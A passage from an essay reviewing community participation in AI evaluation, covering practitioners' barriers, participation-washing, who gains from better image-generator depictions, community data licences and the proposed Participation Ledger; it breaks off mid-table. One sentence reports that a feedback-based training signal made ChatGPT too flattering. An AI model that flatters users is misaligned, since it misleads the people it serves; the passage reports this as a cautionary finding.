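- **Cost:** Participation takes time and money, while companies expect product teams to release products. One practitioner would have done more public engagement if the company's language model had not needed serious work on truthfulness.
- **Responsibility:** It was often unclear whose job participation was. Staff who cared about it could be cut off from the teams that would have to use the results.
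- **Fear of exploitation:** Some worried so much about using communities badly that they wondered whether it would be better not to involve them.
- **Secrecy:** Companies had little reason to publish their methods, which they might regard as intellectual property, or to risk bad publicity.
- **No clear use:** One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect.

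An employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that a consultation can have little influence when the company that commissioned it can reject the result.

The sample was small, and many interviewees were already interested in participation, so the study probably overstates how common it was in the labs. The study is also old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since consulted the public about their models' rules, so its finding that labs made little use of participation may be out of date. Its account of the pressure to release products quickly is probably less dated than its inventory of methods.

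### What practitioners need from a measure

Even a company that wants to measure representational harm may not be able to use a community's instrument. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners in the summer of 2024 who worked on systems built on language models. All 12 had rejected at least one publicly available instrument.

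The practitioners first considered whether an instrument measured what it was supposed to and suited their particular product. If it did, they wanted a score they could understand and act on. One complained that a benchmark gives you a number but leaves you asking "when will this number become problematic". Several put off measuring harms they didn't already know how to reduce. This can leave a community without a fix, because people are less likely to look for one when nobody measures the harm.

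The community rubrics would meet some of these needs well, because each failed criterion points to something a developer could fix. They are less suited to particular products, since the researchers tested isolated objects rather than the scenes people might request in a given product. The automated judge's errors on braille could also put practitioners off. One practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that a few obviously wrong entries made their team question an entire benchmark.

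Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable using public benchmarks, because a model may have seen the test during training. This is less of a worry for the rubrics, since a developer who trained a model to meet the cane criteria would be doing what the participants wanted, as long as nobody took the improved score as evidence that the model could also draw snake boats.

Good instruments can go unused for practical reasons. Practitioners described licences their employers couldn't accept, security rules against sending customers' data to outside tools, and a lack of time to search for existing instruments. One organisation preferred a small set of tests, perhaps 30 cases, that a system must pass before release over a large benchmark. Researchers could fairly easily produce such a set from a community rubric, and developers might be more likely to use it than the full dataset.

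Small communities have a further disadvantage. One practitioner considered building an instrument for their own language, which has few digital resources, but decided against it because few people were likely to use it.

Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 cold emails and found the rest of their sample by other routes. People who had struggled with public instruments may have been more willing to talk, so the study identifies obstacles but not how common they are. It covers language systems rather than image generators.

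### Depth against scale

Harvey and colleagues point out that the better an instrument fits one setting, the harder it usually is to adapt to another. Developers face the same trade-off when they decide how to consult people. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not feasible for thousands of communities.

The workshops involved 27 people for six objects, or 4.5 people per object. At that rate, covering two objects for each of 1,000 communities would require roughly 9,000 places. Paying everyone the British rate of £75 would cost £675,000, which a leading AI company could afford. But two objects are a tiny part of a culture. Covering 100 objects per community would require 450,000 places and cost about £34 million in participant payments, not including the cost of paying facilitators and correcting rubrics. A developer may therefore be right that it can't work in depth on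 everything, but that doesn't excuse doing none of this work.

Cheaper methods lose some of what participants can offer. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting views in writing, for example with the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Practitioners could also start from themes that earlier research has identified. However, live conversation helped win participants' commitment and showed how they wanted others to see them.

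A consultation that was good at the time can also weaken as the product spreads. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, argue that companies may pay for participation early in a product's development but then expect to expand its use without paying for more. As a result, they apply the first users' advice in places where they have consulted nobody.

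Feedback buttons are the lightest form of participation. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular generative AI products and found that 32 collected feedback. Most of the products they reviewed gave no indication of what would happen to it. When the researchers tested a new feedback form with 13 eBay users, some doubted that product teams would read their feedback.

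User ratings can affect a model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. But it is hard to tell from a rating why someone liked an answer, and a sighted person making a slide may not notice that a cane has the wrong handle. A snake boat rower who never uses the product can't rate its outputs at all.

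### What counts as participation-washing?

Light participation can also do harm if a company uses it to look more accountable than it is. Sloane and colleagues brought the warning about participation-washing to machine learning from fields such as international development, where powerful agencies had manufactured local people's consent. They distinguish three kinds of participation: participation as work, such as labelling images; participation as consultation, which is short-term; and participation as justice, which requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. They object when companies use the language of justice without changing their practices.

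Birhane and colleagues describe participation-washing as calling something participation when it isn't, doing participation weakly, or using participants' voices to support aims the organisers had already chosen. The tactic is much older than AI. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs, which made their rule look participatory.

The employee who was sent back for a different answer seems to have experienced the last of these failings. An outside expert interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute described a subtler problem, in which the people running meetings about AI took the expert's presence as approval of what was going on. A participant can therefore lend a project credibility without agreeing with it.

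The definition is rather broad because it includes weak execution. A badly run workshop may waste people's time without misleading anyone. Practitioners who fear the accusation may also decide it is safer not to consult anyone.

### When is light consultation enough?

Johnson and colleagues defend their one-off workshops partly because the workshops required less of participants. This is a serious argument, since someone who is glad to spend an hour explaining what a guide cane looks like may not want to sit on a committee that governs a dataset. Suresh and colleagues, who want communities to have more power, also acknowledge that many people may not want to spend time on governance.

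The other defence is that some influence is better than none. A practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies answer to their shareholders and customers, so even "lukewarm" participation was "already a step". Without a short workshop, the rubric would often be written by a language model or by staff who have never used a cane, and the workshops caught mistakes that GPT-4o had made.

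A light consultation can be worse than none if it replaces something stronger. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's warning that participation without a transfer of power lets powerful people claim to have considered every side while only some benefit. They add that a company's participation exercise can't substitute for laws and democratic decisions. A developer that cited a workshop as a reason not to be regulated would be using the participants against their own interests.

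The defenders have the better case when the question is narrow, participants can answer it from experience, and the organisers pay them and describe the exercise honestly as consultation. It also requires that someone with the power to act has agreed to consider the answer. Sloane and colleagues accept short-term participation if organisers design it for a specific context and keep checking that they are asking the right people. The critics are right when the company has already decided, when it treats attendance as approval, or when the real question is whether to build the system at all, because people can't settle that question without the power to refuse.

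By these standards, the British workshops were a reasonable way to find out how to draw a guide cane, except that no developer had agreed to consider the results. If a company later ignored half the criteria and advertised its pictures as community-approved, that would be participation-washing, no matter how well the researchers had treated the participants.

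## If a model depicts a community better, do its members gain?

Even if a developer adopts a community's criteria and its image generator starts to draw guide canes and snake boats properly, the people who wrote the criteria may gain nothing. Dalal and colleagues argued this in 2024 using the example of Thuy, a fictional Vietnamese activist. They have done this kind of work themselves. Samantha Dalal and Nari Johnson later helped run the 2026 rubric study, and the third author, Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, had worked on World Wide Dishes.

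### The case of Thuy

Thuy receives a single payment for labelling photographs of Vietnamese artefacts. A technology company will use the labelled photographs to train and test its image generator. The company expects Vietnamese people to use the improved model for personal and educational projects. It also expects textbook publishers, marketing agencies and freelance artists to make more accurate pictures of Vietnam. It has not looked into letting participants own or control the data or the model.

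The argument runs as follows:

1. Thuy's work makes the model better at depicting Vietnamese culture. Dalal and colleagues doubt that this always happens, but they grant it for the sake of argument.
2. If Thuy uses the model herself, she gains only if she can afford it, get online and operate it.
3. If she doesn't use it, she gains only if other people make better pictures with it and this visibility improves conditions for people like her.
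4. Better depiction also makes new harms possible, and she has to rely on technology companies to prevent them.
5. Organisers therefore can't assume that participants or their communities will be better off, and should tell them what any benefit depends on.

Dalal and colleagues still want marginalised communities to take part in AI development, and they acknowledge that the case is speculative. Thuy and the company are composites of what the three researchers had seen in their own work, so the case can show how community members might fail to benefit, but not how often that happens.

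### Can participants use the improved model?

The paywall is probably the weakest part of the argument. Many image generators have free versions, usually with a limit on the number of pictures, and anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Thuy may well be able to use an improved generator without paying, though perhaps not the newest one.

Free access doesn't fully answer the complaint that the company is selling participants' own improvements back to them. Even if Thuy's neighbours paid nothing, the company could keep earning money from work it paid her for only once. The complaint is more convincing for the participants as a group than for Thuy alone, because the company could have found another Vietnamese activist to label the same photographs.

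Poor internet connections are a barrier for some of the people whose cultures models depict worst, including the World Wide Dishes contributors who couldn't get online to submit their dishes.

Even when an image generator works well with a screen reader, blind users can't see whether the picture is right. They could ask an AI model to check it, but most of the braille that the automated judge accepted in the rubric study was invalid. A blind person who relied on that check could easily end up with meaningless braille on a slide. Because blind users can't easily pick out and discard bad pictures, they might gain more than sighted users from a generator that usually gets the picture right.

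People who can use these tools seem to want them. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which marginalised communities used AI to make pictures for their own goals, and other research in which poor depictions distressed or frustrated people trying to make media about their own culture. An improved model would help these users directly, whatever its effect on society.

### What better pictures do to the people who see them

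A snake boat rower who never opens an image generator depends on the pictures other people choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which covers five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, reports that people made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI images on offer were stereotyped. Making people aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. A textbook editor in a hurry may likewise take whatever the generator offers, so improving the generator could do more than warning the editor about stereotypes.

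*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) tests whether better pictures change what viewers think. The researchers showed Americans six AI-generated faces and then asked them to estimate a percentage. Some people saw a stereotyped set from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw a varied set from versions the researchers had modified.

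| What people estimated | Stereotyped set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | All white | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | All men | Half men, half women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men who have beards | All bearded | Differing amounts of facial hair |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All with head coverings | Half with head coverings |

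For each question, the researchers also asked 135 people who had seen no pictures. Compared with them, people who saw the varied set gave less stereotyped answers to all four questions. People who saw the stereotyped set gave more stereotyped answers to three, but their answers about the race of people in different jobs did not differ significantly. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference.

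This is good evidence that a handful of AI pictures can shift an estimate, but a changed estimate doesn't necessarily mean a changed attitude. AlDahoul and colleagues asked the question right after showing the pictures, so people may have treated the pictures as a clue to the answer. Someone can also lower her estimate of how many Middle Eastern men have beards without treating any of them differently.

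Research on older media gives a better idea of the effect on attitudes. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* combines 79 cases with 21,857 participants. Mediated contact means encountering members of another group through media, such as a television programme, rather than in person. Positive contact of this kind had a correlation of −0.23 with prejudice, and negative contact had one of 0.31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two things have in common:

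0.23² ≈ 0.05 and 0.31² ≈ 0.10

Positive portrayals were associated with about 5% of the variation in prejudice and negative ones with about 10%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Experiments produced stronger effects than surveys, which suggests that the effect outside the laboratory may be smaller than the average.

A larger review, *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026), covers 155 articles and about 350,000 respondents. It found only a weak link between the tone of media coverage and people's attitudes, and a weaker one for positive coverage than for negative. If AI pictures work the same way, a developer would do more good by removing demeaning pictures than by adding admiring ones.

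The review also found that the tone of coverage was related to attitudes when the judgement came from members of the minority, but not when it came from members of the majority. This is less welcome for Thuy, because it suggests that a marketing agency's accurate picture of Vietnamese people may affect attitudes less than Vietnamese people speaking for themselves, though it is a stretch to apply a finding about opinions in the media to a picture.

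A single picture is unlikely to do much in either direction. Müller et al. (2026), in *Priming effects of emotion based group stigmatization in the news*, found that news reports could trigger some stigmatising reactions, but had no effect on people's general feelings about a group or how they intended to behave towards its members. The experiments with AI faces covered race and gender, and there seems to be no similar test with pictures of canes, drums or disabled people.

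### From visibility to better conditions

Even a real change in attitudes might leave Thuy no better off. Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who argue that representation alone doesn't change people's material circumstances, partly because commercial pressures determine which pictures get made. Millions of people could see an accurate advertisement about Vietnam and do nothing for Vietnamese people. By this argument, Thuy gains only if visibility leads to political power.

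The blind participants in Britain hoped that pictures of braille keyboards would help their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. For that to work, people would have to notice the keyboard, come to care about braille, and put enough pressure on the government to change its budget. The research on media supports a small effect on whether people come to care, but provides little evidence on whether they would then put enough pressure on the government.

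Flattering pictures can even work against a campaign. Wealthy, successful minority characters on television can sometimes encourage viewers to believe that racial discrimination is over, according to an article from the US National Communication Association. A cheerful picture of a blind executive could similarly suggest that blind people have no trouble finding work.

But some gains don't require political power. A blind child might find a cane depicted correctly in a school textbook, and a driver who has seen accurate pictures might recognise a guide cane at a crossing. These gains are small and nobody has measured them, but they could reach many people who never attended a workshop. A participant who joined to help other blind people would have got some of what she wanted. Dalal and colleagues' view is well supported for jobs, income and public services, but it is too strict if they mean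 that a community gains nothing until its visibility becomes power.

### Lost commissions and sexualised fakes

Better depiction could also leave some members worse off. Dalal and colleagues give the example of a textbook company that stops consulting and paying Vietnamese people once a model can draw their culture accurately. This is a loss only if the company would otherwise have hired them, which a company content to print inaccurate pictures would not have done.

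There is little evidence of such losses. In 404 Media's *Inside the Booming AI Pimping Industry*, a creator said her monthly views had fallen from between one and five million to under a million, and that competition from AI-generated accounts was probably one reason. She was guessing at the cause, and her case concerns online creators in general rather than marginalised communities.

The evidence of impersonation and sexual exploitation is much stronger. According to 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome*, a network of Instagram accounts stole videos from real creators and altered the creators' faces to make them appear to have Down syndrome. The accounts then sent viewers to pages that sold sexual content. Choksi and colleagues cite similar AI-generated accounts that sexualised and impersonated people with vitiligo and albinism, two conditions that affect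 skin colour.

Other accounts exploit sympathy to sell products. AFP's *AI generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* describes accounts that advertised products using AI-generated characters with Down syndrome. The same accounts had tried to sell identical products using AI-generated elderly people.

It is less clear that better depiction caused any of this. The people behind the Instagram network took videos from strangers and used tools that already worked well enough, and they apparently did not need a dataset from a disability organisation. A community's refusal to help a developer would not have stopped them. Participation could still increase the danger for people with conditions that models currently depict badly, because a more accurate model would make more convincing fakes.

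The risk also depends on what participants help a model to draw. Being able to draw a guide cane correctly is of little use to someone making sexual fakes, but a collection of photographs of real people of short stature could help them. This is one reason the disability organisations wrote their own licence terms.

Dalal and colleagues point out that communities must rely on companies for protection, although precautions may conflict with profit. Companies can choose to act, as TikTok and Instagram did against some AI-generated influencers after the accounts had found an audience. Hill (2026), in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, reports that the two platforms took steps to remove influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

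Some communities may reasonably decide that they are safer with a model that depicts them badly. Dalal and colleagues describe queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning tools reproduced gay speakers' voices poorly. The researchers decided against building a better tool because others might use it to monitor, mock or imitate gay people. Organisers need to ask participants whether they want an improved model before promising one to a developer, because an objection would be awkward to hear afterwards.

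Overly flattering pictures could do a different kind of harm. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated AI-generated faces at 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for photographs of real people. In a further experiment, people who had seen AI-generated faces judged the same real job candidates less favourably. The researchers found no clear effect like this from retouched photographs. The experiment didn't involve disabled people or pictures that a community had approved. But if a model made every blind person look unusually attractive, people might judge real blind people less favourably.

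### Accuracy and equal standing

Thuy's case rests on the assumption that accurate pictures are worth having, provided the benefits reach her. Engelmann and Susser (2026) question that assumption in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. They draw on political philosophers who argue that justice requires equal social standing as well as a fair share of money and opportunities. The philosopher Nancy Fraser calls the goal "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. This requires that people have enough resources and that institutions don't treat them as inferior. Fraser's example is a wealthy Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop.

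By this standard, depicting a group inaccurately is unjust when it helps lower the group's standing, and correcting the depiction is a remedy only if it helps raise that standing. Engelmann and Susser see three problems with aiming for accuracy.

**Accurate pictures can preserve an unjust situation.** Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched American hospitals at the time, but they also reinforced the idea that medicine was a man's job. Likewise, if few disabled people hold senior posts, an image generator that matched the statistics would rarely draw a disabled manager. Engelmann and Susser think the public should debate how to balance showing a fairer world against people's desire for pictures they can trust.

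Somebody has to decide whether a depiction is accurate. Participation helps by giving communities a say, but the company usually still chooses whom to invite, what participants may discuss and whether their answers change anything.

**An official picture of a group can make one version of its culture the standard.** Cultures change, overlap and contain people who disagree about them. A measure needs a definite target, so its designers have to average those disagreements, take a side or keep several answers. Influential members may then press others to follow the approved version. The participants from Kerala, for example, insisted that a Kasavu saree should be cotton. Another woman in Kerala might wear a silk one and consider it just as authentic. The rubric would mark a picture of her saree as wrong, and if a developer trained a model on the rubric, sarees like hers could disappear from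 its pictures. The workshop participants would have gained some recognition, partly by reducing hers.

Fraser's standard gives a community a reason to consider a picture's effects as well as its content, but it is much harder to apply than a checklist. Engelmann and Susser accept that no metric can measure whether it is met. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can count the crooked canes in its pictures, but has no comparable way to measure people's standing as peers.

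### Is a wrong picture still worth correcting?

The recognition argument does not justify leaving bad depictions uncorrected. Engelmann and Susser themselves say that false depictions can be deeply harmful and that inaccuracy is a useful warning sign. A picture of a braille device with a visual display and meaningless dots does nothing for blind people's standing, and no group of them is asking for it. Media research also strengthens the case for correction, because it linked negative portrayals to attitudes somewhat more strongly than positive ones.

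How much a correction silences people depends on what the developer fixes. Giving the guide cane a straight handle closes off almost no debate about what it means to be blind, because the handle's shape is a fact about an object, and a few experienced users can speak for nearly everyone on it. Putting a cane in every picture of a blind person would close off a great deal of debate, because many blind people don't use one. That correction makes a claim about the whole group, which ten people in a workshop have no authority to make.

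Developers can also correct a stereotype without replacing it with a single approved image. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew Middle Eastern people as strikingly alike, with almost all the men bearded. After they retrained it on varied photographs of faces, the average similarity between its pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 means identical. But this gave Middle Eastern communities no more say in how they were depicted, because none of them chose the photographs and software guessed the race of the people in them.

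A community's own rubric could also allow for variety by ruling out clear mistakes and leaving disputed features open. The guide cane rubric already does this with the red tape on the cane.

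## Which arrangements give participants a firmer return?

Participants get a firmer return when it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A developer can't ignore a signed contract as easily as a good rubric, and it can't easily use photographs that a community refuses to hand over. Most such arrangements are new, and few have yet been tested by a company determined to evade them.

A contract is the most familiar arrangement. The three disability organisations in the Community Scorers project signed contracts that paid for their work. A developer could also promise by contract to run the cane rubric on each new image generator and publish the results, and the other party could sue if it didn't. Neither Community Scorers nor the cane workshops reported such a promise.

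The organisations had also agreed to release their photographs openly. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, so the organisations needed some other way to restrain strangers who might download the photographs.

### Three disability organisations write their own licences

A licence lets other people use a copyrighted work on certain conditions. Choksi and colleagues helped the project leads write one for each organisation's 400 photographs. They first interviewed each lead for about 90 minutes on how the organisation made decisions and what had gone wrong before. The lead of the Kenyan organisation for blind and low-vision people described a contractor who had bypassed the organisation and contacted children's families, which confused the parents.

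All three leads then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright, open licences and Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and AI models. Finally, each lead spent an hour on a video call filling in a worksheet, where they chose between two standard licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. CC0 lets anyone use a work for any purpose without giving credit. CC BY-SA requires users to give credit and to share any adapted version on the same terms. The leads could also add their own clauses on permitted uses, forbidden uses and values. All three chose CC BY-SA because they associated it with more control.

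The Kenyan blindness organisation allowed the photographs to be used for research, AI training and evaluation, accessibility work, and socially beneficial products. People could copy the photographs but not alter them, and the licence forbade using them for pornography, defamation or surveillance. The lead thought newspapers might use the pictures but opposed putting them on social media, where people had previously turned photographs of disabled people into jokes.

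The Kenyan organisation of people of short stature was more open, permitting use in media, research, education and AI development, and was considering commercial use under some conditions. It set the same three prohibitions and also banned stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.

The American dwarfism organisation set the strictest terms. It barred media and for-profit organisations from using its photographs, and ruled out any pharmaceutical or entertainment use, including wrestling, circus performances and costumed characters that reinforce stereotypes. It had long refused to help market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence includes the statement "we do not wish to be altered or changed".

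That licence protects members, but without separate permission from the organisation, companies can't lawfully use its photographs to improve the commercial image generators that most people use. Companies have to ask for that permission, which gives the organisation a chance to negotiate.

Some of the added clauses also conflict with the underlying licence. CC BY-SA lets people adapt a work and use it commercially, but the Kenyan blindness organisation forbade changes and the American organisation excluded companies. A company could dispute which terms apply, so a lawyer should check the wording before anyone relies on it. Choksi and colleagues withheld the full licences to protect confidential discussions.

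The leads' main fear was that nobody would enforce the terms. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would comply, and whether Hugging Face or the organisation would have to watch for misuse. The leads were also unsure how the licences would work in other countries. Their worry is reasonable, because it is hard to tell from a finished image generator which photographs its developer used. Even if an organisation found proof, it might have to take a foreign company to court.

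In a survey afterwards, all three leads agreed that the activity had improved their understanding of data governance. The study shows that organisations can write their own licence terms, but it did not track what happened to the licences later, including whether users obeyed them.

### Māori control of language data

Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation behind the 300 hours of speech recordings, has a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. According to Dalal and colleagues, Te Hiku gives data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep within the speakers' consent and pass any benefits back to Māori people. Another Te Hiku licence, for an interface that lets other software use its language tools, forbids surveillance, tracking and the use of the interface to build collections of Māori language data (Kukutai, 2024).

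Te Hiku also built its own platform to store the recordings and its own models to transcribe Māori speech. Holding the data probably protects the community more than the wording of the licence does, because a company that rejects Te Hiku's terms doesn't get a copy. Speakers can also benefit from Te Hiku's tools even if no large developer ever improves its own.

Other Māori organisations are building on this approach. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five more licences based on Te Hiku's original. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes Te Pā Tūwatawata, a new storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of government sites.

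Researchers have also extended the principle to research data, which may include some evaluations of AI. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) defines a right to authority over Māori research data throughout its life, including reuse. The definition covers data that Māori people generate through research if the data has genealogical links and cultural significance. Ratings of how an AI model depicts Māori culture might qualify, but ratings on other subjects might not. However, this is a principle for researchers to follow, and a company could ignore it unless a law or contract required compliance.

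### African licences that charge some users

African researchers have tried to keep data open while asking more of wealthy users. One project collected more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, but did not release them because no suitable licence would have benefited the people who created them.

*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) describes one such arrangement, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). Users in developing countries may use the data if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner has specified, such as money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the system.

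*NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes the first use of the NOODL licence, on recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves. Tarkowski knew of no other significant use by April 2026, although *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, had also adopted NOODL.

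Tarkowski found that the rules on sharing benefits needed more detail and examples, and that it was unclear what a community could do if a company broke them. The licence also has a gap in that Chinese AI companies owe nothing extra, because the World Bank does not classify China as a high-income country.

Adoption is slow partly because many funders require standard licences, as Creative Commons' *CC licenses, data governance, and the African context* (2026) acknowledges. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, chose a standard licence for openness while accepting that it served African communities poorly.

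The Esethu licence is more specific about money. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language. The recordings are free for research and for commercial use by African organisations. Companies from elsewhere pay a fee, which must fund more paid recording and transcription in isiXhosa. This supports future work in the community, but the original speakers may not receive any of the money.

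Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 hours in a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over a year, that comes to:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

At the original cost per hour, this would pay for less than two more hours of recordings. The projection must rely on much cheaper recordings or much higher income than those assumptions imply, so it is not evidence that the licence can support a community.

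### What a licence on data may not cover

Many participants in an evaluation contribute judgements, which are harder to license than recordings or photographs. Copyright protects the wording of the cane rubric but not the fact that a guide cane has a straight handle, so a company could read the rubric and write its own checklist without owing the participants anything.

Scores have a similar problem. A developer might compare its model's pictures with a community's photographs, find that the model draws braille devices badly, and fix this using other data. The improved model may then contain nothing that the community owns. Anyone can already download the ratings that trained the Community Scorers.

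Standard open licences also don't resolve questions of consent and privacy, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out. The people in a photograph may object to its use even if the copyright holder doesn't.

A contract can cover more than copyright does. An organisation could refuse to hand over a rubric until a company agreed to pay for using its ideas or to report the resulting scores. It would have to do this before publishing the rubric, because afterwards other companies could use those ideas without signing anything.

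### The Participation Ledger

Even a generous contract is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a participant's advice changed anything. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a shared record called the Participation Ledger to solve this. His worked example concerns a tool that generates pictures for public consultations on urban design:

1. Workshop participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the prompt, their reasons, what they have consented to and how much they were paid.
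2. The tool's maintainers change a prompt template and an output filter. They record the change and link it to the participants' complaint.
3. They add a test, consisting of fixed prompts and a scoring rubric that participants defined. The current model passes.
4. A later version of the model fails the same test. A steward, who represents the community, issues a Capability Voucher that pauses image generation in the tool until the maintainers fix the problem and the model passes again.
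5. The people who contributed the test receive a Participation Credit for catching the failure. The organisation running the tool can convert credits into payment under rules set in advance.

The cane rubric would suit this system well, since someone could turn it into a test and rerun it on every version, which would also show whether an improvement had lasted. A voucher could require a passing score before anyone switched the tool on, and could also pause a tool already in use.

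The steward has power only within the organisation that adopts the ledger. A city could pause its own planning tool, but a steward could not stop the company that makes the image generator from selling it to everyone else. Mushkani's draft purchasing clause would let a public buyer treat missing records as a serious breach of contract. The buyer would enforce that clause, so participants would still depend on the buyer unless they had contractual rights of their own.

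Mushkani checked how much of the necessary information was already in the public documents of four urban AI projects. "Partial" means that a document mentioned something but left out details an auditor would need.

| Project | What people contributed | Payment terms | Links from input to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAI, Mid-Space and LIVS | Prompts and preferences for pictures of public spaces in Montreal | Not specified | Partial |
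| EVADIA+ | Views from public consultations, turned into indicators for planners | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Interviews, and ratings of streets and public spaces | Not specified | Partial |
| WeDesign+ | Prompts and edits for urban designs | Reported | Partial |

None of the four projects fully documented how particular feedback led to particular changes. The first project's documents, for example, explained how participants' labels helped train and test a model, but an outsider could not trace an individual complaint to a resulting change. All four also gave only partial information about consent and privacy.

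Mushkani co-wrote publications about three of these projects, so he was not an independent judge. If anything, this makes the gaps he reported more convincing, because he had little reason to exaggerate them. But a missing record doesn't prove that participants had no influence, and the projects may have kept private notes.

The ledger could create its own problems. If people earn credits for tests, someone might submit 20 nearly identical tests of a cane's handle. Mushkani suggests capping credits and awarding them only for tests that stay in use and affect the results. Maintainers could also cheat by leaving out inconvenient contributions. A tamper-evident log would show later edits but not contributions that nobody recorded.

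Payment could pressure someone who needs money into agreeing to broad reuse of her work. A detailed record of who said what might expose people who criticised a powerful organisation. The proposal allows pseudonyms and limited access to sensitive records, which would help protect participants but make independent checks harder.

Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public system. Mushkani checked only that software could represent and validate sample records, so the ledger's vouchers and credits remain untested.

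### A community's own evaluation

A community can gather evidence about a model without the developer's cooperation. *MonitrLLM* presents free software for doing this with ChatGPT conversations. A user clicks a button in the browser, describes the conversation, its purpose and how it went, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and adds a link to the conversation. The software stores the conversation's full text with the user's answers. Communities can change the questions and run the system on their own server.

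In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The average rating was 4.19, but the students reported some kind of failure in about 23% of the conversations. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", which a developer could not have learned from the rating alone.

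Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single exchange. People ask again when the first answer is poor, so this difference doesn't show that longer conversations cause failures. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general.

Participants could view or delete their submissions at any time without creating an account. But the researchers wrote the questions and decided what kinds of failure to count, which they acknowledge falls short of their ideal. As payment, students entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards. This averaged about $11.50 per student, but at least 20 of the 26 won nothing.

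The software depends on ChatGPT's feature for sharing conversations, and the researchers lost some reports because links had stopped working. The software would also need new questions, and perhaps new code, to evaluate pictures of canes. Its main limitation is that developers don't have to act on the evidence. A community would still have to publish the results, complain to a regulator or persuade customers to go elsewhere. The audit of face-analysis software shows that publicity can work, but that audit named large companies and attracted a lot of attention.

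### Trusts, cooperatives, authorship and royalties

A small organisation might do better by joining others. In a data trust, a trustee manages people's data and must act in their interests. In a data cooperative, the members decide together who may use the data and how to divide any gains. Several organisations of blind people could use either arrangement to share a lawyer and negotiate with developers as a group.

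Choksi and colleagues describe practical difficulties with trusts and cooperatives. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can't currently transfer certain rights to a trustee, including the right to have their data erased. Trusts and cooperatives also need money, legal knowledge and members willing to run them. The three disability organisations had little spare money or legal expertise, so the researchers considered a licence more practical.

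Members of an existing organisation may not have an equal say either. The lead of the American dwarfism organisation said its board decided major questions by majority vote, but that members from long-established families had extra influence. A licence or trust can strengthen an organisation's position against a company without giving ordinary members more power.

Shared authorship is a much simpler way to give participants a firmer return. Dalal and colleagues recommend broadening definitions of authorship to recognise community members, and World Wide Dishes named some of its contributors as authors. Contributors keep that credit even if a developer abandons the product. However, authors have to read drafts and put their names to the findings.

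Continuing payment would do more for most people outside research. Dalal and colleagues suggest royalties, so that contributors keep earning as companies use models that depict them. But it is hard to work out how much one photograph or rating contributed to a model. Esethu avoids this problem by charging for access, and the Participation Ledger would pay when someone reuses a test. Neither has yet reported making such payments.

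### What each arrangement asks of a community

Firmer rights usually come with more work. The licence study alone took four hours of each lead's time, before anyone had looked for misuse.

| Arrangement | What participants or their organisation hold | Who can enforce it | Has anyone tried it? | Cost to the community |
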